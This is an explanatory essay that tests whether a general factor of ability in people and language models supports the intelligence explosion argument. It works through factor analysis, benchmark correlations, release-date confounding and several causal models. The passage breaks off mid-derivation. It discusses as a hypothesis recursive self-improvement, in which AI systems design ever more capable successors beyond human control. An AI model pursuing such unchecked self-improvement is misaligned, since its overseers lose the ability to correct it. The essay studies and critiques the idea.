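# Does a general factor of ability show that one quantity can be raised to improve everything? A question for intelligence explosion arguments

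## The intelligence explosion argument and the step in dispute

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine designs a more intelligent machine, which designs a better one, and so on until the machines far exceed human ability. The mechanism is a self-improvement loop, in which a system uses its abilities to increase those same abilities. Many writers call this recursive self-improvement. Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed the idea of an intelligence explosion for six decades. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) attributes to it part of a shift in philanthropy from global health to preventing catastrophe from self-improving AI.

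The argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Later quotations often omit this proviso, though Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* keeps it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

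*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), an earlier essay, describes the same process more concretely. Good imagined engineers who begin with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more they could build "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good thus placed lizard, baby and Newton on a single scale, with more spending moving the machine up it. He allowed that machines might reach a ceiling, where they would be superb at retrieving information but modest at everything that takes real intelligence, but he thought this unlikely.

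### The argument as premises

Three premises and a conclusion capture the reasoning:

1. Machines can design machines, because design is an intellectual activity and machines can come to outdo people at all such activities.
2. A more intelligent machine designs better machines.
3. Intelligence is one quantity, and an increase in it raises all abilities, the ability to design machines included.
4. So each machine can produce a successor more intelligent than itself, and the process feeds on itself.

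Good states premise 1 almost word for word and comes close to stating premise 2. His famous passage does not contain premise 3, but without it the argument supports much less than an intelligence explosion. If a machine designs a successor that is better at designing machines, and each successor does the same, the result is a series of ever better designers. This does not show that the machines also get better at medicine, chemistry or persuasion, unless gains in design ability bring gains in those abilities too.

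Premise 2 also has critics. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls the assumption behind it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He points out that diminishing returns could make this false. If a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the series levels off about 21% above its starting point. Thorstad raises the same doubt, citing evidence from other research fields such as semiconductors, where research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 and Moore's law held only because firms put in far more labour and capital. These objections concern how much each round of improvement yields. They would hold even if intelligence were a single quantity, and Thorstad grants the notion of general intelligence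 for the sake of argument.

The doubt about premise 3 is different. Chalmers notes that the argument presupposes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, since otherwise "more intelligent than its designer" has no meaning. He adopts this as a simplifying assumption and later drops it. Thorstad likewise reads Good's claim as being about an unambiguous general intelligence that machines can have more or less of.

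### Bostrom's three notions of intelligence

Few writers set premise 3 down as a premise. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book-length case for taking the explosion seriously, shows how an argument can lean on it all the same. Bostrom models growth with an equation: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. In symbols,

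dI/dt = O / R.

Once the system does the work itself, O rises with I. If O = cI for some constant c, and R stays fixed, then dI/dt = (c/R)I and intelligence grows exponentially. It grows even faster in Bostrom's worked example, where Thorstad reports that it doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold increase within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. The model assumes that I is a number. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which recasts Bostrom's case as a set of propositions, notes that he draws on quantitative intuitions when he proposes the model.

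Elsewhere in the book the word covers other things. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post of December 2018 on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Bostrom of moving between three notions, with a page reference for each:

- breadth, or the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can perform (page 22);
- a single quantity, measurable along one dimension, that stands for general cognitive effectiveness (pages 70 and 76);
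- planning skill, which takes in prediction, planning and the matching of means to ends (page 107).

According to the post, Bostrom relies on breadth when he argues that a superintelligence would beat people at building AI, since building AI is one of the things people do. He relies on the single quantity when he argues that growth would then accelerate. The equation needs a variable, and breadth doesn't provide one because it covers many abilities, some of which support one another while others are unrelated or interfere with one another. If he uses the single quantity as the variable, he needs a reason to think that more of it makes a better designer of AI. The post's counterexample is a machine that passes IQ tests but is useless at building better machines.

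The complaint about planning skill is the weakest part of the charge. Bostrom uses that notion to defend the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He had already argued for the thesis in a separate article, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). *The domain of orthogonality* quotes the sentence at issue, which begins "By 'intelligence' here we mean something like instrumental rationality". The word "here" limits the definition to that discussion, and a writer may use a term narrowly for one purpose as long as other conclusions don't depend on the narrow sense. Whether Bostrom's other conclusions do is open to argument. The post also rates the plausibility of each outcome Bostrom predicts under each notion of intelligence, and it describes these ratings as vague and subjective.

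The shift from breadth to a single quantity is harder to excuse, because both senses occur in one argument. Good makes the same shift. He defines the ultraintelligent machine by its breadth ("all the intellectual activities"), but his conclusion is about an amount of intelligence that far exceeds the human amount. Premise 3 would connect the two, but when one word is used for both, readers assume the connection and the author never has to defend it.

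### From correlation to lever

A defender of premise 3 can turn to psychology for support. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists describe this pattern with the general factor, or g, the single statistical dimension that best summarises the positive correlations among many test scores. Chalmers mentions g at this point, when he reports that many researchers accept that intelligence exists and can be measured. The inference from g to premise 3 would be that abilities correlate because one thing underlies them, so raising that thing raises them all.

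A few terms from statistics let us analyze this inference. A village school with pupils aged five to eleven will serve as an example.

Correlation is the tendency of two measures to rise and fall together. Statisticians express it as a number between −1 and +1, where 0 means no such tendency. Across the whole school, children who read better also tend to jump further, so reading and jumping correlate positively.

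Variance measures how widely scores spread, and is calculated as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Jumps of 1, 2 and 3 metres have the same mean as jumps of 1.9, 2 and 2.1 metres but a hundred times the variance. When psychologists report that a factor accounts for a certain share of the variance in test scores, they are describing differences between the people who took the tests.

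A common cause acts on two or more measures and so makes them vary together. In the school, that cause is age, because older children both read better and jump further.

An intervention is a deliberate change to one thing, made to see what else changes as a result. For example, a teacher could give a random half of the pupils a month of jumping practice and then test everyone's reading. If the jumpers read no better than the rest, jumping practice does not improve reading, however strongly jumping ability and reading ability correlate.

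The inference from correlated abilities to premise 3 contains two steps, and either can fail while the other holds.

One step infers a common cause from a correlation. That inference happens to be correct for reading and jumping, but the correlation alone did not guarantee this. Pupils who read well may also do well at history because they learn history from books. Reading ability would then raise history scores, and the two would be correlated without a common cause.

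The other step goes from a common cause to a lever, meaning one quantity that somebody can raise and that improves every ability in the set when it goes up. The school is a counterexample to this step. Age lies behind much of the difference between the pupils, but no teacher can make a child older. Teachers can give reading lessons, which help with reading, and jumping practice, which helps with jumping. A table of correlations cannot settle whether a common cause is a lever, however many pupils and tests it covers, because it only records how pupils already differ. Somebody has to change the supposed cause, or find a case where circumstances changed it, and see what happens to the abilities.

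The same inference can be made about machines, with benchmarks in place of mental tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare AI systems. Systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The further step, to the claim that raising one quantity would improve performance on everything, seems easier for machines than for people because engineers build the systems and decide what goes into them.

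The inputs to a language model include training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to produce the model before anyone uses it. Developers divide this computation into stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, a little at a time. Post-training is further training for chosen tasks and behaviour. A defender of premise 3 can therefore point to scale (the size of a model, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it) as something that developers can increase at will. That is a claim about interventions, so it needs its own evidence and does not depend on the inference from correlations.

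### Proponents who do not rely on the general factor

Many proponents of the intelligence explosion do not rely on the general factor, so an objection to the two-step inference does not affect their arguments. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the loop as a system that upgrades itself and so becomes better able to find further upgrades. It does not claim in that description that a single quantity underlies the upgrades, and it lists doubt about how to measure intelligence among the objections to the explosion.

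Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the explosion thesis, takes an economic approach in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further mental labour a system gets back when it puts its mental labour into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The key number, k, was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky's question about AI is whether a round of self-improvement makes possible more than one further round of the same size. One can ask this without a theory of what human mental tests have in common.

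He does define intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to steer events towards preferred outcomes in many fields without wasting computation. But he warns that this definition may be poorly suited to analysing an intelligence explosion, and that if a machine is powerful enough, it hardly matters whether anyone calls it intelligent.

*The singularity overview and framework* (2012) goes further and calls the debate over g a "red herring". It follows Chalmers, who replaces intelligence in the argument with a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. This version still depends on correlations between abilities, because an explosion in programming ability would bring an explosion in scientific ability only if the two rise together in the machines involved. Chalmers warns that correlations found in people may not hold in artificial systems.

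## The general factor: how it is computed and what studies find

Statisticians compute a general factor from a table of scores, with a row for each test-taker (a person or an AI system) and a column for each test. They calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. If every pair correlates positively, the tests form a positive manifold. The general factor is an attempt to summarize each row with a single number while losing as little information as possible.

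### The one-factor model

Statisticians first put all the tests on one scale by giving each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The one-factor model then splits every score into two parts:

score on test j = λ_j × g + e_j.

Here g is the test-taker's position on the general factor, which also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The loading, λ_j, measures how strongly test j is related to g. The remainder, e_j, is the part of the score that g does not account for, such as a skill that only this test requires or luck on the day. The model assumes that the remainders are uncorrelated with g and with one another.

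If the tests have only g in common, the correlation between any two of them must equal the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that g accounts for, so g accounts for 64% of the variance in vocabulary scores and the remainder accounts for 36%. With ten tests, the model can fail because ten loadings have to reproduce 45 correlations.

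The equation does not determine what g is, and it describes only differences between test-takers. If every pupil in a class reads perfectly, reading ability does not contribute to the class's general factor, even though every written test depends on it.

### The first principal component

Many studies report the first principal component, which is closely related to the general factor. It is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between test-takers when the squared weights must add up to 1. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which is the number by which each of the component's weights is multiplied when the matrix is applied to them.

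Take four tests in which every pair correlates at 2/3:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| D | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

No test stands out, so the best weights are equal. Each row of the correlation matrix adds up to 1 + 3 × 2/3 = 3, so the matrix turns the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) into (3, 3, 3, 3), and the first eigenvalue is 3. The four tests have a variance of 1 each, for a total of 4, so the first component accounts for 3/4 of the variance, or 75%. The other three components have eigenvalues of 1/3 each and together account for the remaining 25%.

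The one-factor model also fits this matrix exactly, with a loading of √(2/3), about 0.82, for every test, but g then accounts for two-thirds of the variance rather than 75%. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, explain that factor analysis models only the variance that tests share, whereas principal components maximise total variance and so include some variance specific to each test. Percentages from the two methods are close but not interchangeable.

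The percentage also depends on the number of tests. If k tests all correlate at r, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. At r = 2/3, that gives 83% for two tests and 70% for ten. Four uncorrelated tests would still give 25%, and chance correlations in a small sample push the figure higher. Researchers use parallel analysis to avoid mistaking such correlations for a factor. They shuffle each column of the table separately to break the correlations between tests, recalculate the eigenvalues, and repeat this thousands of times. They keep a factor only if its eigenvalue in the original data exceeds at least 95% of those from the shuffled data. An older rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds 1.

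### Findings in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on diverse mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later research. Psychologists have found this pattern of correlations, called the positive manifold, across test batteries, populations and cultures, and the first principal component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores. In 2004 Johnson and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 between general factors from batteries built independently by different psychologists.

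Johnson's result counts against the suspicion that g depends on which tests a psychologist happens to choose, because people who score high on one battery's general factor also score high on another's. The result does not establish what g is, and psychologists have proposed explanations both with and without a single underlying cause. Because g accounts for 40–60% of the variance, about half comes from other things. In his 1993 survey of the field, John Carroll arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow abilities at the base.

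### How one factor and several can describe the same scores

Carroll's hierarchy contains both one general factor and several separate abilities. A small example shows why this is no contradiction. Suppose that a battery has two arithmetic tests and two reading tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8, and tests of different kinds correlate at 0.4. At least three descriptions fit these numbers exactly:

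- Correlated factors: arithmetic ability and reading ability are two factors that correlate at 0.5, and each test has a loading of 0.89 on its own factor.
- A hierarchy: the same two abilities each have a loading of 0.71 on a general factor above them, which accounts for their correlation of 0.5.
- A bifactor structure: every test has a loading of 0.63 on a general factor and another 0.63 on a separate factor for arithmetic or for reading, and none of these factors correlate.

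Each version gives correlations of 0.8 between tests of the same kind and 0.4 between tests of different kinds, so researchers could not tell the versions apart by testing more people. A principal component analysis of the same battery gives a first component with 65% of the variance and a second, which contrasts arithmetic with reading, with 25%. One researcher could correctly report a dominant general factor, and another could correctly report two distinct abilities.

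Even when researchers agree on the number of factors, the scores determine the loadings only up to rotation, as Maimon and colleagues note. If the tests are points on a map whose axes are the factors, turning the axes changes the points' coordinates without moving the points. An axis through the middle of all the points looks like a general factor, while axes through separate clusters look like separate abilities. Researchers usually choose the rotation that makes the factors easiest to interpret.

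### Findings in language models

Language models also produce a positive manifold, or something near it. In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined the scores of 29 models, mostly GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public suite of benchmarks. The correlations between tasks were largely positive, averaging 0.56. A procedure that balances fit against simplicity favoured three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together, these factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and the researchers concluded that the abilities of language models are not monolithic.

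The same scores nevertheless contain a strong general dimension. The formula for equal correlations also gives the minimum for unequal ones with the same average, so for 27 tasks with an average correlation of 0.56, the first component must account for at least 58% of the variance. That is near the top of the usual human range. The three factors also correlate with one another: comprehension with reasoning at 0.51, comprehension with language modelling at 0.43, and reasoning with language modelling at 0.22. A general factor above them would reproduce all three correlations if it had loadings of 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling, because 0.51 × 0.43 is 0.22. The loading of 1.00 would make this general factor the same as comprehension. Three loadings can usually be chosen to match three correlations, so the match is not evidence for a general factor, but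 it does mean that finding three factors doesn't count against one.

Burnell and colleagues urge caution about the three factors too. They describe their model's fit as somewhat poor, although a Bayesian analysis, which handles small samples better, grouped the tasks in much the same way. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. Both score above 3 on a scale where most models score between −0.6 and 0.6 and no other model exceeds 1.04, so the factor mostly reflects how far those two were ahead of the rest. Still, two of the factors differed in how they related to instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions and answer questions. Models with instruction tuning tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50).

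In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied a much larger sample of 591 models, using 12 tests that they grouped under four broad human abilities. Krakauer reports that their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflected anything like intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much a model had learned.

The general factor still appears with newer models and harder benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

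They took this as a sign that standard benchmarks largely measure the same thing, and built a new test suite from tasks that neuropsychologists use with people. Across ten models, the overall score on the new suite correlated with the average of standard benchmarks at 0.86. One exception within the suite was the image version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of human reasoning in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a visual pattern. The models' scores on it had almost no correlation with the benchmark average (0.09). Ten models are too few to settle the matter, but the result illustrates that a general factor describes the tests used to compute it, and a new kind of test may not correlate with it.

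The research organisation Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order in which two benchmarks rank the models. The median across pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median of 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank on a mathematics benchmark as to its rank on another coding benchmark. Because the benchmarks agree this much, Epoch publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's benchmark results into one number. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, which is expected because it is calculated from them, but its correlation with one benchmark is only 0.46.

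Other researchers prefer more dimensions. Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, with labels such as long-document comprehension, domain knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Some tests that look similar loaded on different factors. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, loaded on reasoning, while TriviaQA loaded less on reasoning and mainly on finding evidence in documents. The eight factors remained stable when the researchers left out 30% of the models at random. Using these factors, the researchers could also predict a new model's results on the remaining tasks from its scores on 12, with little error.

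The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found are not strong evidence against a general factor, because their method could hardly have produced one. They required the factors to be uncorrelated and then rotated them so that each would belong to a few tasks, which spread whatever all the tasks had in common over the eight. Several of the factors are also weakly defined. The one for social and ethical judgment, for example, has no loading above 0.38. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

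A four-axis version of Epoch's index, from 2026, was designed to place people and models on the same scale. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking fits both. Four axes (fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests) predicted held-out scores much better than one axis did. But scores were available for only 6% of the pairings of test-takers and benchmarks, and repeated runs on those scores alone produced different axes. The runs produced a consistent set only with two added assumptions, that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones.

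In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the competing structures. They used answers to individual questions on six benchmarks from more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. They measured how badly each structure reproduced the correlations between questions (RMSEA, where 0 is a perfect fit) and how well it separated right from wrong among held-back answers (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

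| Structure | Assumption | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability behind all the answers | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | A general factor above the benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, all related | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general factor plus a separate one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
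| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the separate factors may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

A model with unrelated abilities fits the correlations worst, so the benchmarks have something in common. The hierarchy, the correlated factors and the bifactor structure tie at 0.05, much as the three descriptions of the arithmetic and reading tests did. The correlated versions do worse on held-out answers, which suggests that they overfit the sample, but the hierarchy and the bifactor structure do almost equally well. Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor structure partly because it is simple and easy to interpret.

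They also assigned questions to benchmarks at random and found that flexible structures still fit well, so benchmark names are a poor guide to what the questions share. When they ranked the models by the estimated general factor, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of those in the top 10% stayed in the top 10%. The general factor is therefore much more reliable for ranking the models overall than for identifying the best ones.

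### Why a sample of models is unlike a sample of people

Psychologists can treat the adults they test as separate draws from one population, but developers build each generation of language models to beat the one before. Krakauer points out that this inflates the correlations between test scores when a sample covers several generations, because early models do badly on all the tests and later ones do well.

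The effect can create a general factor out of nothing. Suppose that researchers score four models from 2023 and four from 2025 on coding and translation:

| | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, model 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2023, model 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 2023, model 3 | 40 | 20 |
| 2023, model 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 2025, model 5 | 60 | 60 |
| 2025, model 6 | 60 | 80 |
| 2025, model 7 | 80 | 60 |
| 2025, model 8 | 80 | 80 |

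Among the 2023 models, the correlation between coding and translation scores is 0. Models that score 20 in coding average 30 in translation, and so do models that score 40. The correlation is also 0 among the 2025 models. Across all eight models, however, it is 0.8, and the first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance. The combined correlation is positive only because both scores rose by 40 points between 2023 and 2025, possibly for separate reasons. One team may have collected more code while another collected more bilingual text.

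Release date affects correlations between models' scores in the same way that age did in the village school. Psychologists account for age by comparing people of the same age, but studies of models often include too few systems to compare only those released around the same time. The 29 models in Burnell and colleagues' study were released over nearly three years. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, citing a benchmark with results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models released so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

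Most developers also train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. A developer who gathers more of it gets more history, chemistry and computer code at once, so scores in all three rise together without any shared skill in using them. Developers also work to improve their scores on the benchmarks that customers and journalists look at, while few people prepare for an intelligence test in this way. A well-funded company can work on every prominent benchmark at once, so the benchmarks may correlate because the same companies put effort into all of them.

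Even a very large sample may contain few independent cases. Hardy and colleagues warn that many leaderboard entries are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a small number of base models. Treating 4,000 such entries as separate systems makes the results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the base models with the most variants.

### Krakauer's study of change over time

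Krakauer tried to separate the general factor from the effect of release dates. He collected published scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

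With all 19 models together, the first component carried 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%, but parallel analysis still supported one factor. All ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, at an average of 0.71, so a model that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others. Pooling models from different dates had therefore inflated the general factor but had not created it. A straight line may not remove the whole effect of time, however, because progress on a benchmark tends to slow near the maximum score. Models released in the same month also differ in size and budget, which may explain some of the remaining correlation.

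Krakauer also divided the models into periods and analysed each period separately. He dropped GPQA Diamond so that enough models would have scores on every benchmark, which left four benchmarks and 22 models.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
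| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

By his account, the share peaked at 92% while every laboratory was taking the same approach of training larger models on more data. It fell once they began to specialise, reaching 64% with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. He suggests that a second dimension was emerging, with deep search for a solution at one end and broad recall at the other.

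The 64% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with four models and four benchmarks, and he calls the second dimension a descriptive observation. In his tests on the earlier periods, shuffled scores for seven models on four benchmarks gave a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. With four models, this would happen by chance more often. The result is therefore compatible with no general factor in the last period, or with one as strong as before.

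His evidence for the second dimension also contains an arithmetical error. He gives the second eigenvalue of the last period as 1.88, well above the Kaiser threshold of 1. But the eigenvalues of four standardised tests must add up to 4, and a first component with 64% of the variance accounts for 2.56, leaving only 1.44 for the other three. The reported figure is too large by a factor of 4/3, which is what results when a program divides by four to standardise four scores but by three to average their products. The corrected value of about 1.41 is still above 1, but the Kaiser criterion is known to keep too many factors in small samples.

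The earlier fall, from 92% to 80% (or 77% on the five-benchmark version), is based on seven or eight models in each period. Krakauer argues that release dates cannot explain it, because there is almost no trend within a six-month period. That holds for April to September 2024, but the period before it lasted thirteen months, and he estimates that scores on MATH were rising by 34 points a year. Some of the 92% may therefore come from pooling weaker models from early 2023 with stronger ones from early 2024. Saturation could also have contributed to the fall. As models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, the differences between them shrink until much of what remains is due to chance, so correlations with other benchmarks drop even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. Krakauer's tests establish that there was a general factor in each of these two periods, but not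 that it became weaker.

A finding that he calls the "great rotation" depends on one model, DeepSeek V3. When he added models in order of release, DeepSeek V3 turned the direction of the first component by 6.4 degrees, far more than most other additions did. Removing it from the full set turns the direction by 5.6 degrees.

In his last analysis, Krakauer removes the general factor from the benchmark scores and correlates what remains. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then correlate negatively, and the average over all ten is −0.24. He concludes that models gain in one ability at the expense of another, but the procedure itself produces most of this negative correlation. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the general factor, so each model's remainders must add up to nearly zero, and a model that is above its general level on one benchmark must be below it on others. If the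 remainders vary equally across benchmarks, their average correlation must be about −0.25.

The individual correlations are more informative than that average. MATH and GPQA Diamond are still positively correlated, at 0.59, as are GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond are negatively correlated, at −0.80. Of two models with the same general score, one can therefore be relatively better at hard scientific and mathematical problems and the other at routine arithmetic and short programs.

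## Different causes that produce the same general factor

In the earlier worked example, the four tests all correlated with one another at 2/3, and a general factor with a loading of 0.82 on each test reproduced those correlations exactly. At least four different arrangements of causes produce these same correlations, but they differ in what happens when somebody raises one of the causes. That difference matters for premise 3, which is a claim about raising something.

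### Four mechanisms behind one table

The natural unit for these changes is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. On a test with a variance of 1, one standard deviation is one point.

The simplest mechanism is a common cause. Here g is a real quantity that contributes to each of the four test scores with a weight of 0.816, so raising g by one standard deviation raises all four scores by 0.82.

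Sampling produces the same table without g. Suppose test-takers differ in four unrelated elements, each with a variance of 1, and each test score is the sum of three of them. Test A leaves out element 1, test B leaves out element 2, and so on. The variances of unrelated elements add up, so each test has a variance of 3. Any two tests share two elements, so their covariance (the average product of the two scores' distances from their means) is 2. Because the tests have the same variance, their correlation is the covariance divided by that variance, or 2/3. Raising element 4 by one standard deviation adds one point to tests A, B and C, which is 1/√3, or 0.58, of their standard deviation, but doesn't change test D, which leaves that element out.

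Under mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. The psychologists van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrowed an equation that biologists use for species that benefit one another:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_j x_i / K_i.

Here x_i is the current level of ability i, a_i is its growth rate, K_i is the limit it would reach alone, and M_ij measures how strongly ability j helps it. The sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by a_i x_i and multiplying by K_i then leaves K_i − x_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j = 0. For all the abilities together, this is

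x = K + Mx.

Each ability settles at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. With four abilities and every coupling M_ij equal to 0.2, the solution for ability A is

x_A = 1.25 K_A + 0.42 (K_B + K_C + K_D),

and the other three follow the same pattern. An ability's own limit counts three times as much as each of the others, so weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1 are enough for working out the correlation. If the limits are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, an ability has a variance of 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. Two abilities have a covariance of 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8, and 8/12 is again 2/3. Raising A's own limit by one standard deviation lifts A by 3/√12, or 0.87, and each of the others by 1/√12, or 0.29.

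Correlated investment puts the common cause outside the system. Suppose that AI developers pay for separate work on each ability, that the score on a test depends only on the money spent on that ability, and that richer developers spend more on everything:

spending on A = 0.816 × budget + 0.577 × priority given to A.

If the budget and the priorities are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, spending on A has a variance of 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. Any two abilities share only the budget, so they correlate at 2/3. Raising spending on A by one standard deviation raises A's score by 1 and leaves the other three unchanged. Raising the budget by one standard deviation raises all four scores by 0.82, but only because the extra money pays for work on each ability.

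| Mechanism | What somebody raises by one standard deviation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | g | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Sampling | Element 4 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Mutualism | The limit of ability A | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Correlated investment | Spending on ability A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the causes follow bell curves, the four mechanisms produce the same distribution of scores down to the last detail.

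### Spearman, Jensen and the single cause

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists proposed causes that are easier to measure, including information processing speed, working memory, brain size and neural efficiency. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that these matter for intelligence but report that none is generally accepted as the single cause of g. Arthur Jensen, a well-known later defender of g, called it "a biologically based variable". In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) complain that his book on g never gets much further than that.

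In Spearman's original theory, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the general factor. This implies that for any four tests, the correlation of A with C times that of B with D must equal the correlation of A with D times that of B with C. His own data roughly obeyed this rule. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), recounts how larger and more varied sets of tests did not obey it. Psychologists then added further factors and kept g as the largest. The revised theory fits the data better but rules out far fewer patterns of correlation.

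The 2017 paper on network models describes two ways to interpret a general factor, as a common cause or as a summary. Readings from a set of mediocre thermometers share a general factor, temperature, which causes them all. An economic index also summarises many correlated numbers, but it does not make any company succeed. Raising g would raise the scores if g is like temperature, but if it is like the index, people can raise it only by raising some of the things it summarises.

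### Sampling and process overlap

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised by 1914 that Spearman's data did not require a general factor, and he used dice to demonstrate it. In the mature version of his theory, the mind contains a large number, N, of "bonds". He left the nature of a bond open, and elsewhere he listed inherited genes, pieces of information, practised skills and habits of thought among the things that performance depends on. Test j calls on each bond with probability p_j. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the algebra. Two tests share p_j p_k N bonds on average, so their correlation is

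r_jk = p_j p_k N / √(p_j N × p_k N) = √p_j × √p_k.

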